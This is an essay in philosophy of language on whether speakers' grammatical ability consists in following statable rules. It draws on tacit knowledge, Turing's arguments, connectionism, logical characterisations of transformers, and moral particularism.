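Gareth Evans proposed an answer to Quine in 1981, and Martin Davies developed it in 1987. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One theory of this language states the meaning of each sentence separately, so it needs a hundred axioms, or basic statements. Another has an axiom for each of the twenty words and a principle for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to each sentence.

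Evans thought that one of these theories could still be right about a speaker and the other wrong. According to Wright (1986), the proposal is that the axioms describe a speaker's dispositions, and the theory has to fit the causal structure of the physical states, presumably brain states, that underlie those dispositions. Davies required the causal structure to mirror the structure of the theory. If a theory derives the meanings of ten sentences from an axiom about one name, then a single state of the speaker should help explain why the speaker understands all ten.

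We can apply this test to the three grammars. Suppose a speaker who has never met the word "pear" hears "the child ate the pear". Or suppose that an injury destroys one item in the speaker's memory that involves "apple". The grammars predict different results:

| | One list of nouns | Separate lists | List of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further sentences with "pear" that the speaker now accepts | 10 | 3 | 0 |
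| Sentences lost with one item (in the separate lists, "apple" as an object) | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Suppose a speaker has heard "pear" only as an object. If their grammar has one list of nouns for both subjects and objects, they will immediately accept "the pear devoured the child". If it has separate lists, they will first have to hear "pear" used as a subject. So even when different grammars allow the same strings, there can be a fact about which one a speaker uses, and patterns of learning and loss are evidence about it.

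Young children sometimes say "goed", which they have seldom heard from adults, so they have probably extended a pattern from verbs like "walked". But the error doesn't show what form the pattern takes in the child's mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network on English verbs and their past tenses. The network, a program of connected units that adjusts its connections as it learns, made similar errors although nobody had given it a rule.

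In the early 1960s, psychologists tried to test whether speakers carry out Chomsky's transformations in their heads by measuring how hard people found different sentences. If speakers do, a sentence that needs more transformations should take more effort. This idea is usually called the derivational theory of complexity (discussed in Pereplyotchik's *Psychosyntax*, 2017). Early results supported it, but later ones did not. For example, people did not find "The child was bitten" harder than "The child was bitten by the dog", even though the shorter sentence required one more transformation in the grammars of the time, to delete the final phrase.

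The failure does not refute transformational grammar as a description of English. It also doesn't prove that speakers lack transformations, because the test assumed that speakers carry them out one after another and that each takes extra effort. But a linguist who drops those assumptions also gives up the evidence that the experiments were supposed to provide, and needs another reason to think that speakers use transformations.

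### A skill without stored rules

Michael Devitt argues in *Ignorance of Language* (2006) that linguists were wrong to treat a grammar as a theory of the speaker's mind. He draws a comparison with honeybees, whose dances show other bees where to find food. Biologists have worked out rules that relate the form of a dance to the direction and distance of the food. These rules describe the dances but not how a bee's brain produces them, which may involve nothing like the rules.

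According to Devitt, a grammar describes the sentences that competent speakers produce and understand. Their competence is a skill that has to yield sentences that fit the grammar, but they may have this skill without representing the grammar's rules. He sees no significant evidence that they do represent them.

Experiments suggest that people represent something when they process sentences. After hearing a passive sentence, people are more likely to describe an unrelated picture with a passive, even if the two sentences share no important words. Readers of "The horse raced past the barn fell" seem to settle on one structure and then have to find another. Pereplyotchik draws on both kinds of evidence to argue that listeners build mental representations of a sentence's structure. But representing a sentence's structure is different from representing the rules of the language. A person can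 likewise recognise a square without having a stored definition of one.

A system can also have rules built into it without storing a statement of them. A simple pocket calculator contains no written instruction to "carry the one", but it has a circuit that carries in the same way for every sum. Pereplyotchik similarly treats grammar as a set of dispositions built into the processes that handle language. This position falls between Chomsky's and Devitt's, and it seems more plausible than the picture of a little man with a library. It also preserves much of what a defender of operative rules wants, because someone who understood the calculator's circuit could write down the rule for carrying.

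Some skills may have no parts that correspond to rules. In a calculator, an identifiable circuit does the carrying. A speaker's skill might depend on a very large number of small influences, each affecting how the speaker handles many sentences, so that no part of the system does the job that any one rule of grammar describes. The rules would then fit the speaker's behaviour but not the system that produces it.

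### How many grammars does one speaker have?

Pullum complains that Chomsky never explained how we could recognise a brain state as an inscription of one particular grammar. Matching causes to axioms is a partial answer, because it can exclude many rival grammars. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, argues that it can't narrow them to one, at least if having a grammar means being in a brain state with certain typical causes and effects.

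An altered grammar of English could be identical to the ordinary one except that any phrase of the same type as "the key to the cabinets" means "the cat" if it is at least 100,000 words long. The two grammars give the same meaning to every phrase that anyone will ever use. English speakers wouldn't take such a long phrase to mean "the cat", so it seems obvious that they have the ordinary grammar. But they wouldn't understand it as the ordinary grammar requires either, because nobody could keep track of it. Linguists excuse that failure as a matter of performance, and Balcarras points out that the failure to take the phrase to mean "the cat" can be excused in the same way.

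A follower of Davies could reply that speakers have no mechanism corresponding to the strange rule about cats. Balcarras answers that a mechanism of this kind takes a speaker from one mental state to another, and that we need to know what these states are. They can't be beliefs, because a student may learn in class the basic principles of pronunciation she already follows, and come to believe them, without believing all their consequences. If we define the states by their causes and effects instead, we can reinterpret them to suit the altered grammar, and the problem returns.

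He concludes that either having a grammar doesn't determine the structure and meaning of a speaker's sentences, contrary to what Chomsky thinks, or having a grammar isn't a matter of typical causes and effects. He prefers the first option but says he doesn't know which is correct.

Balcarras's altered grammar does little to weaken the idea that speakers use rules of some kind. If a speaker's brain can't settle what a phrase of 100,000 words means, we might accept that nothing settles it, and the evidence would still favour one list of nouns over two. Another of his examples matters more, because it counts against choosing the simplest of the remaining grammars. A grammar of the kind Chomsky now favours has an exact equivalent in another notation, whose set of rules can be exponentially larger, and we could discover that the brain's mechanisms correspond to the larger set. So even if speakers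 use rules, those rules might be far longer than the best grammar a linguist could write, and finding them might not give anyone a usable rule book.

### From speaking correctly to using these rules

Every grammar that allows the right strings predicts the same judgments about which strings are grammatical, so those judgments alone cannot show that speakers use a particular set of rules. A linguist would also need evidence on which the rival grammars make different predictions, such as which sentences a speaker learns, loses or gets wrong together. That evidence would have to favour the proposed rules over their serious rivals, including the possibility that the speaker simply remembers the cases.

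The linguist would also have to repeat this for each part of the grammar, because speakers may handle some of their language by general rules and some by memory, just as a schoolchild may remember seven times eight but work out seventeen times eight. Strong evidence that English speakers use a rule to make verbs agree with their subjects would not show that they use one to tell that "devour", unlike "eat", needs an object.

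## Do the laws that run a brain or computer settle the question?

A linguist may never find out which rules a speaker's brain uses, or whether it uses any. But a brain is a physical object, and physicists can often write down exactly the laws that physical objects obey. Many people therefore think that an account of grammatical ability must exist, whatever the brain turns out to be doing. We can set out their argument in steps:

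1. A speaker's ability to tell sentences from other strings of words depends on the physical workings of the speaker's brain.
2. The brain obeys the laws of nature.
3. A computer with exact instructions can calculate what those laws imply.
4. So an exact procedure exists that takes any string and gives the speaker's response to it.
5. So the speaker's grammatical ability has a rule-based account.

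Nothing in the argument is special to language. If it works for grammar, it works for cooking and for recognising faces.

### Calculating what a brain will do

Few scientists now dispute the first two steps. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was less sure of the second. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and that accepting telepathy meant giving up the idea that our bodies simply obey the known laws of physics and similar ones. Later researchers failed to reproduce that evidence reliably.

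The third step is easiest to defend for what Turing called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn each second unless a lever holds it still. A small table gives the wheel's next position:

| | Now in position 1 | Now in position 2 | Now in position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever released | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lever holding the wheel | 1 | 2 | 3 |

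A digital computer can store such a table and look up each move, so with enough storage it can imitate any machine of this type. For larger machines, the table quickly becomes too long to write out. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. But that computer's wiring diagram and program describe the same behaviour in a few pages.

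A brain isn't a discrete-state machine. Turing acknowledged that a small error in measuring a nervous impulse may make a large difference to what the next nerve cell does, so a digital computer might not be able to predict the brain exactly. But he compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. The analyser might give a slightly different answer each time it calculates π. A digital computer can't predict each answer, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and nobody who sees only the answers could easily tell the two machines apart.

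This reply works well for grammar. Speakers reject "ice-cream me the" every time, so tiny disturbances in the brain evidently don't affect that judgment. They may accept a doubtful sentence one day and reject it the next, but a procedure that gives the probability of each response describes their judgments about as exactly as anyone could want.

People often support the third step with the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can work out anything a person can work out by following exact instructions with pencil and paper. But the thesis is about following instructions, and a brain may be doing something else. Whether a computer can calculate everything that physical systems do is a separate question about nature. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard wave equation can turn a starting condition that a computer can calculate into a result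 that no computer can calculate. Their starting condition is very artificial, and nobody has found anything like it in a brain. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, argues on the website Calculemus that Turing thought the brain's action must be computable, and he defends this reading against the philosopher Jack Copeland. The third step is therefore plausible, but it is an assumption about physics that no theorem about computers establishes.

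If we grant it, the fourth step follows, but the procedure needs the state of the speaker's brain as well as a string of words. Because that state changes with tiredness and with every sentence heard, the procedure describes only how one person would respond at one moment, including that they would stop listening to a string of a million words.

The fifth step is the weakest. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine behave as its designers didn't intend, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces something false. A machine with no fault might repeatedly print "0 = 1". The laws governing the machine predict this output, but they don't imply that the equation is wrong, because that depends on what the symbols mean. An exact simulation of a speaker would likewise reproduce the speaker's mistakes, such as accepting Pullum's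 Watergate sentence. To derive a grammar from the simulation, we would have to add a standard of correctness, such as the verdict most speakers reach after careful thought. The argument doesn't show that such a standard exists, or that it gives a definite answer for every string.

So at best the argument shows that a mechanical description of how speakers respond exists. It gives no reason to expect a short or readable one.

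### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing discussed the relation between rules and physical laws in reply to what he called "the argument from informality of behaviour". He began by agreeing with his opponents that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible situation. One might have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause another difficulty later. Turing thought that no set of rules could cover every eventuality, even with traffic lights.

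In Turing's reconstruction, his opponents argued that a person who had a definite set of rules for regulating their life would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so people cannot be machines. This argument is fallacious because something could be a machine without having rules of that sort. It has the same form as "If it is raining, the street is wet; it isn't raining, so the street is dry", which is invalid because the street could be wet from a burst pipe.

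Turing suspected that the argument seemed convincing because people confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts, such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be aware of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and nobody decides to obey them.

If we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, the argument no longer commits the fallacy. Turing thought that something is a machine of some sort if and only if complete laws of behaviour govern it, so if people had no such laws, they would not be machines. But his opponents now have to show that there are no such laws, which is much harder than showing that there is no complete set of rules of conduct. We can find laws of behaviour only by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we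 could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

In grammar, a rule like "devour needs an object" is a rule of conduct, because a learner can be aware of it and follow it. Linguists' failure to complete a list of such rules does not show that speakers' responses lack exact laws. But Turing's reply does not show that these laws exist. Even if no search can rule them out, an unsuccessful search is no evidence for them, so the case for them has to come from the physical argument above.

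### The Manchester program

To make his point "more forcibly", Turing described a small program, using 1,000 units of storage, that he had set up on the Manchester computer. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number, and he suggested that even a thousand years wouldn't be enough.

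*Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) traces the example to a discussion in Manchester on 27 October 1949. Michael Polanyi, who later wrote about the cyclist, said that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. According to the notes of the meeting, Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it could be impossible to find out what program somebody had put into even quite a simple machine.

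Turing never published the program. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that it imitated a cipher machine, since he had broken German ciphers during the war and still advised British intelligence. They work out that 1,000 units came to 40,000 binary digits, which is about two pages of print, and that the computer could carry out roughly 1,000 instructions in two seconds. One candidate is a ten-wheel version of the German machine that British codebreakers called Tunny. It would work like this:

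1. The machine receives a letter as five binary figures, such as 01101.
2. Each of its ten wheels has pins around the rim, and the pin at the reading point gives a 1 or a 0. The wheels form two groups of five, so each group gives a five-figure number.
3. The machine adds both numbers to the letter, figure by figure, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If the numbers from the wheels add up to 00100, the reply is 01001.
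4. Every wheel turns by one pin, so the machine will add something different to the next letter.

The wheels have only 403 pins, but they don't all return to their starting positions until the machine has taken about seven quadrillion steps. Even so, an unmodified copy of this machine would probably have been too weak for Turing's challenge. Anyone who chooses the input and sees the reply can work out what number the machine added. Each figure of that number depends on only two wheels, so it repeats after at most 1,763 steps, which would take about an hour at two seconds a reply. Copeland and Proudfoot allow that Turing may have modified the design or used a different one.

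Whatever its design, Turing's program had an account in nearly every sense. The account was exact, short and readable, and the computer followed it, but people who saw only the numbers might never have found it. The example proves that an account can exist even if observers can't find it from behaviour, which is what Turing needed to show against Polanyi. It doesn't prove that a speaker's ability has such an account. We know the Manchester program had one because Turing wrote the program, but if there is a program for speaking English, nobody wrote it.

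The example also doesn't show that an account of the brain would be impossible to find. In 2017 Thwaites and colleagues attributed to Turing an argument they named "Turing's Wager", which is roughly that if a small program would take a thousand years to work out, the far more complicated brain must take longer. Copeland and Proudfoot reply that Turing never said this and that the conclusion doesn't follow. People design ciphers to resist analysis, so a more complicated system could be easier to understand if nobody had tried to hide how it works. Language is a good candidate for such a system, since children have to learn it from what they hear.

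### Planets, pig pens and a sealed computer

Hubert Dreyfus answered arguments of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do*. Differential equations accurately describe how a planet moves round the sun, but the planet isn't solving equations or following rules. So even an exact physical description of a speaker's brain wouldn't show that the speaker is following rules.

Dreyfus also thought that such a description would be little use to artificial intelligence researchers. They wanted rules that connect meaningful things, such as words and facts, whereas physics describes sound waves and electric charges. Calculating the physics might also be impossible in practice. He cited an estimate by the physicist Hans Bremermann that a computer as large as the earth, running for as long as the earth has existed, could process fewer than 10⁹³ binary digits. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes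 to do the calculation, but a mechanical description can exist even if no computer could ever run it.

Dreyfus's other main reply was that a theory of linguistic competence is not a theory of how people use language. He thought linguists might succeed in formalising competence, but that this wouldn't show that anyone could formalise use. His example was the sentence "The idea is in the pen". In a conversation about promising authors, a listener understands it at once. A machine with rules about which objects fit into fountain pens, playpens and pig pens would have to reject the sentence or guess, because an idea isn't a physical object. Dreyfus thought people can instead see that a use of words is odd and still make sense of it in a way that isn't arbitrary.

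That is a fair criticism of machines with fixed rules about pens. It now looks wrong as a claim about all programs, since language models are programs and interpret such sentences easily. It also has little bearing on the narrower question about grammar, because a grammar only has to allow "The idea is in the pen" as a sentence, not explain what someone means by it.

Four years before the book appeared, Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers in a hostile draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert 1968). He accused Dreyfus of an "unthinkable fallacy", that is, declaring a formal procedure impossible merely because one can't think how it would work. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a computer couldn't use context to interpret words, since each word helps to fix the context and the machine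 would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered that one could say the same of the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1.

Papert's best example is a computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Suppose the machine is sealed and we have no copy of its program. We can easily find approximate descriptions of how it decides which cube goes where, but we may never find the exact one. Papert imagined that an observer who didn't know what was inside would conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". The observer would be wrong, but Papert, like Turing, had stipulated that the box contained a program.

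Papert also conceded a point that helps Dreyfus, which is that in an important sense nobody can formalise the criteria the sorting computer uses, even with the program in hand. When people ask for a formal account of what makes something a game, they want an account of players, prizes and contests, not of nerve cells. The sorting program is more like a description of nerve cells, because it consists of instructions for moving data around and contains nothing like "if six edges are visible, then it is a cube". So a program can reproduce a judgment exactly without stating a criterion in terms of the things judged. A linguist who asks for the rules of English is likewise asking about nouns and verbs, and the physical argument doesn't show that an account in those terms exists.

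### A book of under ten kilograms

David Chapman, a former artificial intelligence researcher who writes Meaningness, argued that people don't solve Bongard problems by working within a system of rules. In these puzzles, one sees six pictures on the left and six on the right and has to find the rule that separates them. For instance, the left-hand shapes might all be convex, or every triangle on the left might be larger than the circle beside it. Chapman based his claim on the fact that almost any feature could matter. He expected readers to respond with the physical argument that, by the Church–Turing thesis, people can't do anything a computer can't, so whatever people do is an algorithm and therefore a system.

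His first answer is that the objection would imply that even careless, irrational thinking is systematic. If people are algorithms, they are still algorithms when they think that way, so being an algorithm doesn't make a way of thinking systematic.

His second answer is that what he calls a system has to fit into the ten-kilogram rule book described earlier. If a person is an algorithm, he expects that algorithm to be "incomprehensibly vast" and too strange for anyone to follow accurately. He says "probably" because nobody knows enough about how minds work to be certain.

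Ten kilograms of office paper is about 2,000 sheets, or 4,000 pages if printed on both sides. At 3,000 characters a page and eight binary digits a character, Chapman's book could hold about 10⁸ binary digits. Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, so a copy of the brain's contents would fill between a hundred and ten million such books. But he thought that most of this capacity stored visual impressions, and that 10⁹ digits, or ten books, would probably be enough for a machine to pass as a person in conversation. Grammar alone could need even less. So we can't tell from the brain's size whether the rules of English would fit into Chapman's book.

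Meaningness adds that the Church–Turing thesis probably has almost nothing to do with thinking, which Chapman calls half an answer. The thesis may imply that people can't solve problems that no computer can solve, such as determining for every program whether it will stop. But people can be rational or irrational without solving those problems.

Chapman is right that a vast algorithm can exist without giving anyone a usable rule book. But he goes too far in concluding that for now we have to act as if such thinking weren't systematic at all. An incomplete set of rules can still be very useful. For example, the English Resource Grammar covers most sentences of ordinary text, and a learner can rely on the rule that "the" comes before its noun.

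### Exact at one level only

Even if physics gives an exact account of the brain, there need not be exact laws at every level of description, from nerve cells up to thoughts and sentences. A simple machine that holds a single digit shows why. At each step, it doubles the digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 4 becomes 8 and 8 becomes 6. Each digit determines the next. But suppose we describe the machine only as "low" when it holds 0 to 4 and "high" when it holds 5 to 9. From 0, 1 or 2 it stays low, but from 3 or 4 it goes high. Someone who knows only that the machine is low now can't predict its next state, because "low" doesn't distinguish 0, 1 and 2 from 3 and 4.

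In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that laws about concepts are only approximately true of intuitive thought. In the neural networks he was writing about, exact equations describe the numbers that units pass to each other. A concept such as "coffee" corresponds to a pattern of numbers across many units, and the pattern varies somewhat with the context. He therefore argued that exact laws hold only at the level of the units. He compared this to physics, where Newton's laws describe large objects very well but quantum mechanics gives the more exact account.

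One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as whether the current rises or falls when someone increases a resistance. Given unlimited time and a proper question, the network always gave answers that agreed with Ohm's law. Under less favourable conditions, it could break the law. The network contained only many weak tendencies for certain answers to go together, and nothing inside it corresponded to the law. A linguist who studied it would still be tempted to attribute the law to its competence and the lapses to its performance.

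Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the main objection to views like Smolensky's in 1988. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A system with rules for combining subjects, verbs and objects will have both abilities or neither, but someone could build a network that had only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network always has both, it must implement the rules, so exact laws hold at the level of concepts. Smolensky therefore needs to explain why thought is so regular at that level. But something very regular can still have exceptions, so the objection doesn't establish that the laws are exact.

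The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson took a position between these two in *Representations without Rules* (1989). They agreed with Fodor that thinking involves representations structured much like sentences, but denied that any exact rules determine which representation follows which. In their view, one thought tends to lead to another unless something interferes, and they doubted that anyone could list everything that might interfere while describing only thoughts.

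Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that this position conflicts with the networks that were supposed to support it. A network's units follow exact rules, and an interpretation assigns a representation to each pattern of numbers. He argued that together these determine rules for the representations too. The machine that doubles digits shows how Horgan and Tienson can answer him. It has exact rules for its digits and an exact interpretation of each digit as low or high, but no exact rule for what follows "low". This reply works only if different patterns can stand for the same thought and lead to different results. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens in people.

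If Smolensky or Horgan and Tienson are right, speakers' responses could still have an exact description at the level of units or nerve cells. But there might be no exact description of a speaker's thinking in terms of noun phrases and verbs, which is the kind linguists have been trying to write.

### A network as a sentence of logic

We know the laws that run a computer are computable. Anyone with a copy of a language model can run it, so its program and stored numbers form a mechanical description of what it does. Its makers may still not understand it. Turing considered the possibility that engineers would build a working machine by largely experimental methods and then be unable to describe satisfactorily how it operates.

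Exact rules for some of these networks exist even in a traditional logical notation. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) studies transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using a weighted average of information from the others, a step called attention. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every transformer of a certain kind, a single logical sentence gives the same yes-or-no answer as the transformer on every input, however long.

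The logic can express "some position in the string", "every position" and "at least half of the positions". Suppose that we want to accept strings in which some number of a's comes first and the same number of b's follows. Merrill and Sabharwal give a sentence that combines three conditions:

- At least half of the positions contain an a.
- At least half of the positions contain a b.
- No b comes before an a.

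The string "aaaabbbb" meets all three. "aaabbbbb" fails because only three of its eight letters are a's, and "baaaabbb" fails because it starts with a b.

The proof first replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. It then connects these circuits in the same way as the transformer's parts. The combined circuit has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In 1990, Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed that circuits of this kind recognise exactly the sets of strings definable in this logic, provided a simple enough procedure can lay the circuits out.

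The theorem applies only if the network's stored numbers stay the same for all inputs, the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, and it gives its answer in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal say that the result still holds for a network that predicts the next word, but that the proof fails if the network adds the words it generates to its own input, which is how language models write text. This limit is important because some transformers can carry out any computation if they are allowed to write intermediate steps, according to a later result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites. The theorem shows that every transformer meeting its conditions has a matching sentence of the logic. It does not show the converse, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that many sentences have no matching transformer.

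The theorem doesn't limit the length of the logical sentence. The one about a's and b's is easy to read because it describes a simple pattern. A sentence that matched a trained network would have to reproduce the effect of all its stored numbers, and a large model has billions. Related results suggest how long such a sentence could be. For the transformers that *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers, the translation method produces a formula whose size is exponential in the size of the network. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) also finds exponential growth when it converts another class of transformers into formulas, but much slower growth when it converts formulas into transformers. If each additional stored number doubled the length of the formula, a network with 300 of them could need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. A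 cleverer translation might produce a shorter formula for a particular network.

Merrill and Sabharwal hope their logic could help researchers interpret networks, because each part of a logical sentence states a condition on the input, whereas the inner parts of a network only turn some lists of numbers into others. They left translating real networks into this logic to later work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists connecting such formal results to trained models as a central challenge. Until someone makes that connection, the most useful complete description of a particular language model is the program and the numbers its makers already have, and nobody can learn the rules of English by reading those.

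## Does handling new cases prove there is a pattern to state?

Speakers agree about the grammaticality of many sentences that none of them has heard before. A perfect physical description of one speaker's brain wouldn't explain this agreement, because it would describe only that speaker. One explanation is that grammatical sentences have something in common, which each speaker has picked up from examples. If so, people's success with new cases is evidence of a pattern, and a pattern seems to be something one could state.

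Philosophers have developed this argument most fully for morality. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, aimed it at moral particularists, who deny that any set of principles determines which acts are right. One of their examples also shows why someone might become a particularist. We judge an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. A further fact might change the verdict again, and particularists doubt that any principle could allow for all such facts in advance.

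### What a learner has to pick up

López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, quotes the main premises. We can arrange them like this, where a "descriptive" fact is one that we can state without moral terms:

1. Two possible worlds that are exactly alike in all descriptive respects are also alike in all moral respects.
2. So a complete description of a world determines whether a given act in it is right.
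3. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases.
4. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
5. They couldn't do this if the right acts were a random collection. So right acts share a pattern that lets a learner go from old cases to new ones.
6. A pattern that nobody could know would be no more use to a learner than a random collection. So people can, at least in principle, know the pattern.
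7. The pattern is a descriptive one, unless rightness is a special property over and above all the descriptive facts.

The exception in the last step is a view that the philosopher G. E. Moore held at the start of the twentieth century. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that particularists who retreat to it misrepresent their position by presenting an old doctrine about moral properties as a new one about principles.

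The first two steps don't establish a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith acknowledge. A list could assign every possible world a random verdict and still give identical worlds identical verdicts, so the argument depends on the claim about learning.

Their non-moral examples include what separates tables from chairs and how people recognise a new game as a game. The argument carries over to grammar: speakers learn from finitely many sentences and then agree about new ones, so the grammatical sentences must share a pattern. It looks stronger there, because people disagree about ethics much more than about whether "the" comes before its noun. But it applies only where speakers agree, so it gives no reason to think that any pattern settles a case like Mortimer's "as I have made it clear to you".

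The answer also depends on what "pattern" means. Jackson, Pettit and Smith use the word in a weak sense, for whatever "enables projection" to new cases. It need not be a single shared feature. Wittgenstein suggested that games have nothing in common and are linked only by overlapping similarities. For example, patience and poker both use cards, poker and tennis both have opponents, and tennis and bouncing a ball against a wall both use a ball. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would answer that these four games still share the feature of using cards, having opponents or using a ball. An accurate condition for games would have to be much longer, since this one also includes lawsuits, which have opponents.

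If a pattern is whatever enables people to handle new cases, then people who can handle them have, almost by definition, picked up a pattern. The fifth step is safe on this reading, but we learn very little from it. The pattern could be too long for anyone to write down, and it might not be one that anyone would recognise as a rule.

### Going on without a common feature

*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) collects several replies to the argument. The most radical comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who had argued in an earlier essay that people can master a moral term even if the acts it applies to share nothing that can be expressed in non-moral terms. To apply the term to new cases, a person has to share the outlook of the people who use it, including what they find funny, outrageous or forgivable. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly man who dances in a colourful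 costume for his aged parents. In China, he writes, people would regard the dance as an act of filial piety. A foreigner might notice what several such dances have in common, but still not see why they are pious or be able to pick out other pious acts.

McDowell claims only that there need be no pattern in the acts themselves, which is enough to answer an argument that there must be one. But people who share an outlook must be alike in some way, or they wouldn't agree, so the pattern may lie in their responses. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this view "restricted particularism". López de Sa gives the example of the philosopher David Lewis's view that a thing is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under suitably reflective conditions.

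Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that people who argue about morality appeal to similarities between acts, not between reactions. For instance, they expect someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide to point to a relevant difference between the two. López de Sa accepts that people argue this way, but defends restricted particularism by suggesting that people in a moral discussion assume they are disposed to value the same things.

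Applied to grammar, Lewis's proposal would be that a string is English if and only if competent speakers would accept it on reflection. This is very short and may well be true, but it can't replace a grammar, because anyone applying it would have to consult a speaker. Making it an exact procedure would require an exact description of how speakers respond, which the physical argument in the last section was meant to guarantee.

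The moral particularist Jonathan Dancy has a different explanation of how people learn. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins. This suggests that learners remember what typical birds are like and judge other cases by their resemblance to those birds. Tsu adds that if people simply recognised a feature shared by all birds, it would be hard to explain why penguins take longer. That isn't decisive, because people also rate some even numbers as better examples than others, though all are divisible by two. And if resemblance to typical birds did settle every case, we could write a procedure that gives points for feathers, a beak and flight and sets a pass mark. That procedure would be a pattern in the weak sense, even if no single feature belonged to every bird.

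Dancy also has a more direct reason to doubt that wrong acts have a common basis. Dabbagh (2006), in *Moral Reasons*, quotes him as saying that an action can become wrong in many different ways, and that there need be no way of capturing them all at once. Someone who believes in principles may hold that the same verdict must apply to any relevantly similar act. When an exception turns up, they add another relevant feature. Dancy points out that if this continues, the list will eventually include every natural fact about the case, and the principle will apply only to exact duplicates. A grammarian who repairs every mistake by adding an exception for one sentence faces the same danger.

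If a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, it is hard to see how experience of old cases helps with new ones. In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Nate Jackson (2016) thinks that John Dewey's work on imagination gives particularists a better account of learning from cases than Dancy's. In another article, Jackson acknowledges that particularism would face a serious objection if its supporters couldn't make sense of moral education.

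A third alternative comes from John Horty's work on reasoning with defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something overrides them. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies, but will withdraw the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that if all that birds share is a set of defaults, then they have no true common feature, and the particularist is right. That conclusion would matter much less for grammar, because a complete list of defaults, with instructions about which one applies when they conflict, would be a rule-based account even if no default held in every case. "Add -ed to form the past tense", for example, is a default that irregular verbs such as "go" override.

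Tsu uses "jade" as an example of a word that applies to things with no common feature. People apply it to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Both share the feature of being either jadeite or nephrite, but he considers this trivial, because nobody who believes in moral principles would be satisfied with such a list. A rule-based account, however, can include a list of two items, and the list becomes unsatisfactory only when it is very long.

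Tsu also cites the philosopher Jay Garfield, who argued that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it. But nobody has produced a convincing one for "game". The challenge is fair, though people might be able to learn complicated patterns they can't state. Tsu claims only that Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't shown that there must be a pattern, and he leaves open whether there is one.

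### Plus and quus

In the example behind Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules, a woman has never added a number as large as 57. When somebody asks her for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic says that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, called quus:

- If x and y are both smaller than 57, x quus y = x + y.
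- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. She might say that she has always followed the instruction to count out two heaps and then count them together. The sceptic can ask how she knows that she didn't mean something equally strange by "count". Or she might say that she has always been disposed to answer 125. Kripke replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give certain answers, but that doesn't make them the right answers to addition problems.

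The example makes it harder to infer a particular pattern from agreement. If a thousand people agree on every sum they have ever done, their answers fit addition, quus and countless other operations. Agreement on the next sum rules out some of these but leaves countless others. A defender of Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reasonably say that something must explain why everyone answers 125 rather than 5. But shared dispositions would explain it, and we have just seen that dispositions determine what people will say, not what they ought to say.

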